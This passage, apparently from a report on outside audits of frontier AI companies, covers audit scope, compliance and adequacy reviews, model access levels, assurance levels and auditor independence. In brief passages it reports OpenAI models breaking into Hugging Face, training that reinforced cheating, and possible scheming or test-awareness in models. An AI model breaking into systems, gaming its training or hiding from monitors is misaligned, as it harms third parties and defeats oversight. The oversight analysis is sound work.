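The lead auditor should therefore also look at how the company makes decisions and what it does with its computing hardware, since an unannounced training run could be its riskiest activity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly did this by assessing the risks from AI that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Tests of released products would miss those risks. Auditing a whole company is expensive, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may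 cover only one part, provided the auditor's conclusion reflects that limit.

The parties can also agree to exclude questions from an audit. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators from METR spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what the models had done. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the agreed scope excluded "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed." In its own analysis, OpenAI reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. The investigators could not check that part of the explanation because it was outside their scope.

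Apollo Research wants outsiders to audit training runs too. According to MINT Research's summary, Apollo argues that a model might show signs of scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) partway through training that are no longer visible by release. Auditors would examine intermediate versions of the model, then the training data, and then how the developer responded to warnings.

### Compliance and adequacy

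An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. The two are easy to confuse because both can end with "we found no significant problems".

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Its policy page records that it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so a compliance auditor could mark that promise as kept. METR (2026) came much closer to judging adequacy by reviewing the report's content. It found the evidence generally clear, but saw problems with the strength of the reasoning in multiple places.

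Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy only if the framework contains promises that a company can break. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing risk reports, and an auditor can check whether they were published. But the policy describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and it recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that various harms are unlikely. An auditor can't say whether an argument is strong without judging adequacy. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and would ideally have third parties decide which arguments suffice.

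Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace optional wording with conditions. A company that writes in its framework that it "may" consult outside experts hasn't committed to doing so. If the framework instead specifies the test result after which the company must consult them, an auditor can check whether it did.

Next, the auditor turns each promise into controls, which are specific measures that are either in place or not. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after launch. Their controls include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The auditor tests a random selection of controls and notes any deviations. She could instead grade the framework's own wording without turning it into controls, which is cheaper but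 leaves more to interpretation. A more elaborate method grades each process on a five-level maturity scale, often with the third level as the target.

The criteria for an adequacy audit have to come from outside the company: a law, a technical standard, common practice in the industry, or the auditor's expertise. AI auditors still have few agreed standards, so the company can dispute the auditor's criteria as well as her facts.

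### What an ISO certificate attests

Organisations can also have themselves audited against a published international standard. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage its AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against 42001. The international standards organisation ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published 42006 in July 2025 to make such certification more consistent and credible (ISO, 2025). Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, the competence of auditors, the time an audit should take, checks between certifications, and the suspension of certificates (ISO/IEC, 2025).

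IEC (2025) classes this certification as a third-party assessment, so it counts as independent here. But it covers the management system of an organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. A certificate means that a certifier found the required processes in place within a stated scope, not that anyone attacked the organisation's model or that the model is safe.

Even if the benefits department held a 42001 certificate, that might not settle whether 60 wrong confirmations a month is too many. NIST's framework also leaves that question open. A certificate is still useful to a buyer, because an organisation with no process for finding errors probably won't find many. The buyer should check that the certificate covers the team that runs the chatbot, and ask separately for test results on the version on sale.

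### Access to the model

An auditor with black-box access to a model sees only its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, she can examine and modify everything inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need white-box access, and also calls for "outside-the-box" access to material such as documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests.

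The case against relying only on a model's answers rests on three problems. There are far too many possible questions to cover, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. She also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. And a developer that knows her questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets the auditor search for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety training by training the model further on a few harmful examples.

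White-box access can also provide better evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. From the answers alone, she can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, she can test whether a second program can detect from the model's internal activity whether a user has said he is liberal or conservative. If it can't, the chatbot is much less likely to be tailoring its answers. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still being developed.

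*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also argues that the answers in such an audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is harder to defend now that models often suspect they are being tested. The two papers otherwise conflict less than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

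Outside-the-box access matters most for a compliance audit, because auditors cannot find out whether a model's red team finished before the launch by querying the model.

Deeper access makes leaks more likely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) rates white-box access as both the most accurate basis for evaluation and the greatest security risk, because an evaluator who sees a model's internal activity may be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

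Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by giving auditors the same kind of remote interface that outside red teams use, or by having them work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Their contracts with auditors can also penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk to its know-how, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

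Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved. This prevented Google from reading the questions and the evaluators from copying the model's weights.

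MINT Research reports several limits to the pilot. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, Google's services helped verify that the enclave was genuine, and nobody published a score. The enclave needed less than 5% extra computing, so most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The pilot is good evidence that auditors can keep their questions secret when testing a small model. However, the evaluators still judged the model by its answers, so the pilot doesn't meet Casper and colleagues' objection.

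### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, because an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they do | What they could still miss |
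| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Versions of one system through an interface, with filters on or off; an organisation chart and signed statements | Run private tests and some red teaming, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, abilities that are hard to bring out |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal signals from key models, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records, staff from several teams | Repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare practice with policy | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
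| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inside of every model, all relevant staff and decisions | Monitor models and computing use continuously, review major decisions as they happen | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and the hardware itself | Send in several independent teams, inspect without warning, check chips for tampering | New ways of cheating, compromised chip suppliers |

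Higher levels support stronger conclusions. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular launch. At level 3, she could say that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place. Level 4 conclusions are meant to hold even if a well-funded company or government is trying to cheat, which would matter for a treaty between the United States and China.

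Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, they suggest that "most advanced" could mean any company that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the previous year. They thought level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They were much less certain of their dates for the higher levels, possibly early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4.

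The cost figures are loose estimates, as the paper says. A more serious weakness is that the two recommended levels assume the company is broadly honest. At level 1, auditors accept most of its statements without checking them, and at level 2 they assume the sample is representative and nobody is deceiving them. Such audits can catch carelessness, which may well be the more common problem, but they offer little protection against fraud.

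Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation.

### From evidence to follow-up

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance audit into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, indicates how a company intends to run itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work. Technical evidence comes from system logs and test results. The kinds later in this list are generally more confidential and more revealing. An auditor who reads only board minutes will struggle to find out whether anyone follows the rules the board adopted.

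Interviews can turn up problems that staff never mentioned to their managers. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, want the launch to go ahead, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, and a clear explanation from management of what staff are free to say. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

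The company should see the draft findings so that it can correct errors and add evidence, but it may also use this chance to talk the auditor out of her conclusions. METR (2026) addresses this risk by publishing two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the February version and one of a revised version from March. An appendix explains how they differ, so readers can see what changed after the first review.

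The published report should cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them, any exclusions, and the recommendations. It should also describe the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, says the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also try to mark conclusions that rest on evidence readers can't see.

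Before the audit starts, the company should decide what it will delay if the result is bad. It might agree not to release another model until it has fixed its process for deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Homewood and colleagues note that a company that delays nothing keeps its flexibility but has little incentive to act on the findings. Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion should expire when the facts behind it change, such as when the company changes the model or its safeguards.

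Auditors can come every year, after events such as a release, or whenever the company invites them. Yearly audits are standard in many industries, though staff may behave better when they expect one. The effect of an event-based rule depends heavily on which event triggers the audit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy required an outside review if a model was "highly capable" and the company had significantly redacted its risk report. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. In April 2026 Anthropic also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, to request a review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the trust had not done so for the August report.

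### Five releases and one late test

A hypothetical developer's safety framework contains the sentence "We red-team every model before release." The company made 20 releases last year and has hired an auditor to check its compliance.

She first turns the sentence into controls. Each release must have a dated red-team report on the version that customers received, and testing must have finished before anyone outside the company could use the model. She compares the company's list of releases with its announcements and billing records to check that no release is missing, and then picks five releases at random.

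| Release | Testing finished | First outside access | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 February | 17 February | 14 days before |
| B | 9 April | 14 April | 5 days before |
| C | 12 June | 3 June | 9 days after |
| D | 28 August | 8 September | 11 days before |
| E | 30 October | 2 November | 3 days before |

One late test in a random sample of five is weak evidence about the other 15 releases. By the same kind of 95% bound that applies to red-team results, the tests for as many as 12 of the 20 releases could have been late. Comparing dates is quick, so the auditor asks for the dates of the other 15 and finds that all of those tests finished in time.

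The auditor then looks for the cause. The approval form for release C, dated 2 June, has a tick beside "red teaming". In an interview, the launch manager says she took this to mean testing was under way. The head of the red team says nobody asked her. She had signed each form herself until May, when the company replaced her signature with the tick box. Releases D and E used the same form, so they met the rule only because their launches happened to come after the tests.

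The auditor writes up the deviation so that a reader can follow it from the rule to the remedy:

| Part of the finding | What the auditor writes |
| --- | --- |
| Criterion | "We red-team every model before release." |
| Deviation | Testing of release C finished nine days after the first 400 customers received access. |
| Evidence | Release log, red-team report, approval form and two interviews. For 15 other releases, the auditor compared dates only. |
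| Cause | Since May, the launch manager has ticked a box in place of the red team's signature. |
| Effect | Customers used the model while 30 of the planned 200 hours of testing remained. Those hours revealed no serious flaw. |
| Recommendation | Make the release system block outside access until the head of the red team signs. Define "release" in the framework. |
| Company's reply | The 400 customers had a preview. The public release was on 15 June, after testing. |

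If the reply is right, the company complied in all 20 cases. The framework doesn't define "release", so the auditor has to interpret it. She keeps her finding because people outside the company were already using the model, and she prints the reply beside it. If the framework had defined a release as a public launch, she would have had to withdraw the finding, no matter how risky the preview was.

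The verdict also depends on the scale. The company fails on a pass-or-fail scale because it promised to test every model, but it is partially compliant on a scale with a middle grade. An auditor who only had to decide whether it had "substantially complied", as in Illinois, might well say yes. The parties should choose the scale before they see the evidence.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The company said the delay had allowed for better tests, judged that it posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations to six months. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse voluntarily. But it had changed the rule it broke, and an outside auditor could have checked whether the new interval was reasonable or had been chosen for convenience.

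Suppose the invented developer instead asks whether its red teaming is adequate. The auditor then needs a criterion from outside the framework. She decides that red teaming is adequate if experts test the system for at least 80 hours and all serious flaws are fixed before outsiders get access.

| Release | Expert hours before access | Serious flaws unrepaired at access | Compliant? | Adequate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
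| A | 120 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 16 | 1 | Yes | No |
| C | 170 | 0 | No | Yes |
| D | 16 | 0 | Yes | No |
| E | 12 | 0 | Yes | No |

Four of the five releases were compliant, but only two were adequate, and one of those two broke the rule. Release B had a known serious flaw when customers received it. The framework requires the company to test its models but doesn't mention repairs, so a compliance auditor would have no deviation to report.

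The company could reasonably object to the 80-hour threshold, since every release except B would have been adequate if the auditor had required only 10 hours. She therefore has to justify her threshold, perhaps with evidence on how long experts usually need to break similar models. The compliance audit would lead to a recommendation to fix the company's approval form, and the adequacy audit to a recommendation to rewrite the framework so that it requires enough testing and the repair of serious flaws.

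The compliance audit is roughly level 2, because the auditor relied on logs and interviews. At level 1, she might have accepted a signed statement that the company red-teams every model, and she would probably have missed release C.

### Signs of a weak audit

A reader should first find out who chose the criteria. The company writes the rules in any compliance audit, but this becomes a problem when it also chooses the controls and the sample, or presents the result as proof that its models are safe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

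An audit without interviews is weak even if the documents are in order. The approval form for release C was complete but wrong, and the auditor learned why only by talking to the two people involved. Interviews with senior executives are a poor substitute for talking to those directly involved, since executives may not know how their staff fill in a form.

The report should also state what the company withheld and what the auditor didn't examine. Every company has some legitimate secrets, so a report that mentions no limits on access has probably left them out. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods. For example, "We found no dangerous capabilities" means much less if the auditor could only send prompts to the finished product.

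By these signs, some serious proposals describe weak audits. The "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues outline uses only high-level documents and perhaps interviews with executives, assesses the framework as written, and delays no releases whatever the result. The company only has to announce that the review took place. They think a leading developer could manage this for its first review. It may be useful practice, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it.

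Unless the auditor follows up, readers can't tell whether the company carried out the recommendations. For the invented developer, following up would take an hour. The auditor would ask an engineer to try, in a test copy of the release system, to give customers access to a model that the head of the red team hasn't approved.

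## Choosing the auditor and protecting its independence

The auditor who discovered the late test of release C had a reason to leave it out of her report. The developer had chosen her, was paying her and had let her see its records, and it could hire somebody else next year. She could have left the test out without lying, by accepting that a preview isn't a release or by classing the lapse as minor.

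Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron while Enron was hiding its debts. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, cites the case to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though that threat should have given it a reason to be honest.

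### When leniency pays

Suppose an audit brings the auditor $500,000 a year in profit. She expects the client to keep her for ten more years if her report is favourable and to drop her if it isn't, so a strict report would cost her $5 million. A lenient report carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost her firm $40 million, an expected loss of $2 million. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare the usual remedies.

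| Arrangement | Profit lost through a strict report | Expected cost of a lenient one | What pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The client chooses and pays her | $5 million | $2 million | Leniency |
| She also makes $2 million a year from consulting for the client | $25 million | $2 million | Leniency, by far |
| She must hand over to another auditor after one more year | $0.5 million | $2 million | Strictness |
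| A regulator assigns her and pays her from a pool | Nothing | $2 million | Strictness |
| Liability raises the cost of a scandal to $120 million | $5 million | $6 million | Strictness, barely |

Illinois bars fees that depend on the result of the audit. That rule wouldn't change the first row, because the auditor gets this year's fee whatever the result and still risks losing the next ten years' fees.

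Under a levy, developers pay into a common pool that funds the auditors. The sums are small for this industry. Five audits at $1 million each would cost 0.01% of a combined $50 billion in AI spending. But a levy does little to protect independence if each developer still picks its own auditor, so it works best when a regulator assigns the auditors.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this combination on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year experiment published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment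 doesn't show how much each change contributed. AI audits are also harder to check this way, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a developer's red teaming was adequate, while emissions have a correct value that a second person can measure.

If a regulator assigned auditors, it might send an expert in cyberattacks to a company whose main risk is biological, or choose an auditor for political reasons. Developers would also have to open their records to people they had no part in choosing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would only license IVOs, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

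Rotation gives a company a new auditor every few years. Since Enron, US law has required the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step down after five years, and the EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten. Each auditor knows that a successor may notice what she overlooked. But a new auditor needs months to learn how the company works, and rotation has little effect early in a term. With four years of profit still to come, the auditor in the example would lose $2 million by being strict, the same as the expected cost of being lenient.

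A ban on selling other services to the same client would remove the largest conflict in the table. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors of public companies from selling specified services to the companies they audit. But organisations able to examine a frontier model often earn their income from tools and consulting, and some might give up auditing rather than the rest of their business.

Making auditors liable for false statements doesn't require a regulator to choose the auditor. Liability works best for statements that can be proved false in court, such as "all 20 tests finished before release", and it may push auditors towards vaguer ones. It also has less effect on small organisations, because they can't lose more than they own. For an auditor with $10 million in assets, a 5% chance of scandal means an expected loss of at most $500,000, whatever damages the law allows.

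Governments can also audit AI systems themselves. UK AISI has no clients to lose, and government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. But public salaries are lower, ministers can change the mandate, as they did in 2025, and a government that wants a domestic AI industry also has a conflict of interest. The conflict is even clearer when the government runs the system being audited, as with the benefits chatbot.

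Of these remedies, assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a pooled fund has the best evidence, but Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have all left the choice of auditor to the company.

### California's designation and register

The two laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 mostly concern who is fit to audit. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and explain its methods, has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest, and stays free of control by the company it assesses. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature on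 its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, and the agency will set procedures for suspending or removing one.

A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill described IVOs as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. That would make them suited to adequacy audits. However, no company has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

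One possible incentive is protection in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. More developers would probably have volunteered for audits on those terms, but they would also have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. In its proposal for a federal framework, Anthropic (2026) opposes such presumptions for companies that comply.

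AB 1405 is compulsory, but for auditors rather than for AI companies. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering with the same agency. A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these rules, among others:

- Auditors may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
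- They may not audit a system or control that they materially designed or operated for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- The report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in her access.
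- Auditors keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, and may not punish employees who report misconduct to the state.

Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final text dropped this restriction, so a lead auditor could accept a job with the company days after signing the report. The auditor has to give the report only to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

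If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove her after giving her a chance to correct or contest the problem, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules. This brings in people who have long experience with conflicts of interest but may have little with language models.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill premature because neither comprehensive standards nor qualified auditors existed yet, according to a 2025 analysis from the California Legislature. Lawmakers later moved the start date from 2027 to 2029, which partly answers the objection but means the Illinois audits begin a year before the register opens. The register may list few auditors of frontier developers at first, because SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

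### Virginia's study

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let IVOs apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed only orders a study. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes IVOs and also sponsored SB 813, gives the votes as 84–14 and 40–0.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible. The commission had to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what standards companies already follow and what a framework would cost. If it favoured a framework, it also had to examine licensing and which agency could run the framework. The General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent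 Verification Organizations* (2026) lists a budget of $25,000 for the study, about a twelfth of the lowest estimate for a single level 1 audit of a frontier developer.

A licensed, honest auditor can still look at the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's audits of hiring software as an example of too narrow a scope. The benefits department has a similar problem when it chooses an auditor, because a licence to assess biological weapons risk would be no evidence that the holder could spot a wrong answer about carers' earnings.

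### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that the public could verify a slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

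There are reasons to embed evaluators besides checking a slowdown. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the outcome, but its argument fits the facts of the July break-in.

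Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also worries that auditors who get a desk and a badge and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". It is hard to give auditors this access and also keep them at a distance, because an auditor who spends months talking to staff will get to know them wherever her desk is. Limiting how long each auditor stays would probably help more than moving the desk.

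Chiodo said that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to withhold information has "already lost the game" on safety. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical. Some redaction is unavoidable, since a report could contain instructions for an attack. The main concern is the "proprietary" category, because it could cover almost anything a company knows about its own models.

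Two companies have since let independent evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's arrival on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and from the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

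| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Power to block a finding | None | None just because the finding is unfavourable |
| What the company may have removed | Sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, with Anthropic deciding what falls into them | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

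Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also reports that Anthropic has no veto.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms restrict the kind of evidence Chiodo considers most important. Under them, the auditor of release C might have had to leave out the reason for the late test, because she learned it only from interviews.

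Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will use its own platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to audit the same training afterwards. AB 1405 would bar it from a covered audit if it had played a material part in the work.

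Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It named Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture is a consultancy that announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Readers of Accenture's findings will want to know how it keeps its evaluations separate from that business.

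### What METR could publish

The first results from Anthropic, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In August Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it said it had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close to 2 the company's estimate was.

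In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the second conclusion even though Anthropic presumably didn't like it.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also describes the redaction right as covering any non-public information,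 which is broader than the fixed categories reported in October.

So Amodei was right that an embedded evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding, and Edwards was right that commercial interests would influence the redactions. Those redactions may also have served safety, if the details would have helped competitors move faster, but readers can't tell whether that was the case. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that, with stated exceptions, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The later assessment was based on deeper access but gave readers less of the evidence.

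A report published three weeks after the announcement is too early to show whether METR has been captured, but its earlier work provides a baseline. In May, before it had desks at Anthropic, METR found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence. If METR's reviews become gentler over the next few years without better evidence from the company, that could be a sign of capture.

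Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But a regulator employs those examiners and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its funding from fees on all of them, much like a levy. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

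### Researchers who test without an invitation

Outside researchers who use the public version of a model don't have to please a client, but they also lack the protection of a contract. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid behaviour that a red team needs to try. To the company, a researcher who gets a chatbot to produce something harmful looks the same as a person who wants the harmful thing. The company may close the researcher's account, and she may fear a lawsuit.

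In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that large developers protect people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for the research (a technical safe harbour). Longpre and colleagues regard companies' own access programmes as a poor substitute, because a company that selects its researchers can favour sympathetic ones.

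Criminals might call themselves researchers. To guard against this, independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, and a company could review suspensions afterwards against published rules. The promises wouldn't give researchers deeper access, and a company can't waive the criminal law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, but someone who tests a chatbot for discrimination or bad advice may not count as a security researcher.

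The benefits department could write such a policy on one page. It might allow researchers to pose as invented claimants, limit how many messages they send so they don't slow the service, forbid them to look for real people's data, and ask them to report a serious flaw privately and wait 30 days before publishing it. Without a policy like this, the social scientist who sends questions from 500 invented claimants might lose her access halfway through.

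### Too few auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because it can't audit a role without one. People with the skills to fill these roles can usually earn more by building models than by auditing them. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, says that reviewers need expertise suited to the particular system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

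Auditing only the frontier developers would not take an enormous number of people. The EU code's drafters expected its safety duties to cover 5 to 15 companies. Keeping a team of six at each company all year would take 30 to 90 people. If each team stayed for four months, as Apollo's will, the audits would take 10 to 30 person-years of work annually. But few organisations could supply these auditors today. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it hard to replace and gives both companies some influence over its future.

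The shortage of qualified auditors also weakens most of the remedies for conflicts of interest. Rotation requires a second qualified auditor, assignment requires several, and a long ban on working for former clients could discourage people from becoming auditors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Public funding would have an advantage over company funding, because an evaluator with a secure grant can afford to lose a client.

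### Before signing the contract

A department or company that commissions an audit can fix many of these problems in the contract, at little cost. It should ask:

- Who picks the auditor, and who can dismiss her? For the benefits chatbot, this should be the department's audit committee rather than the product manager.
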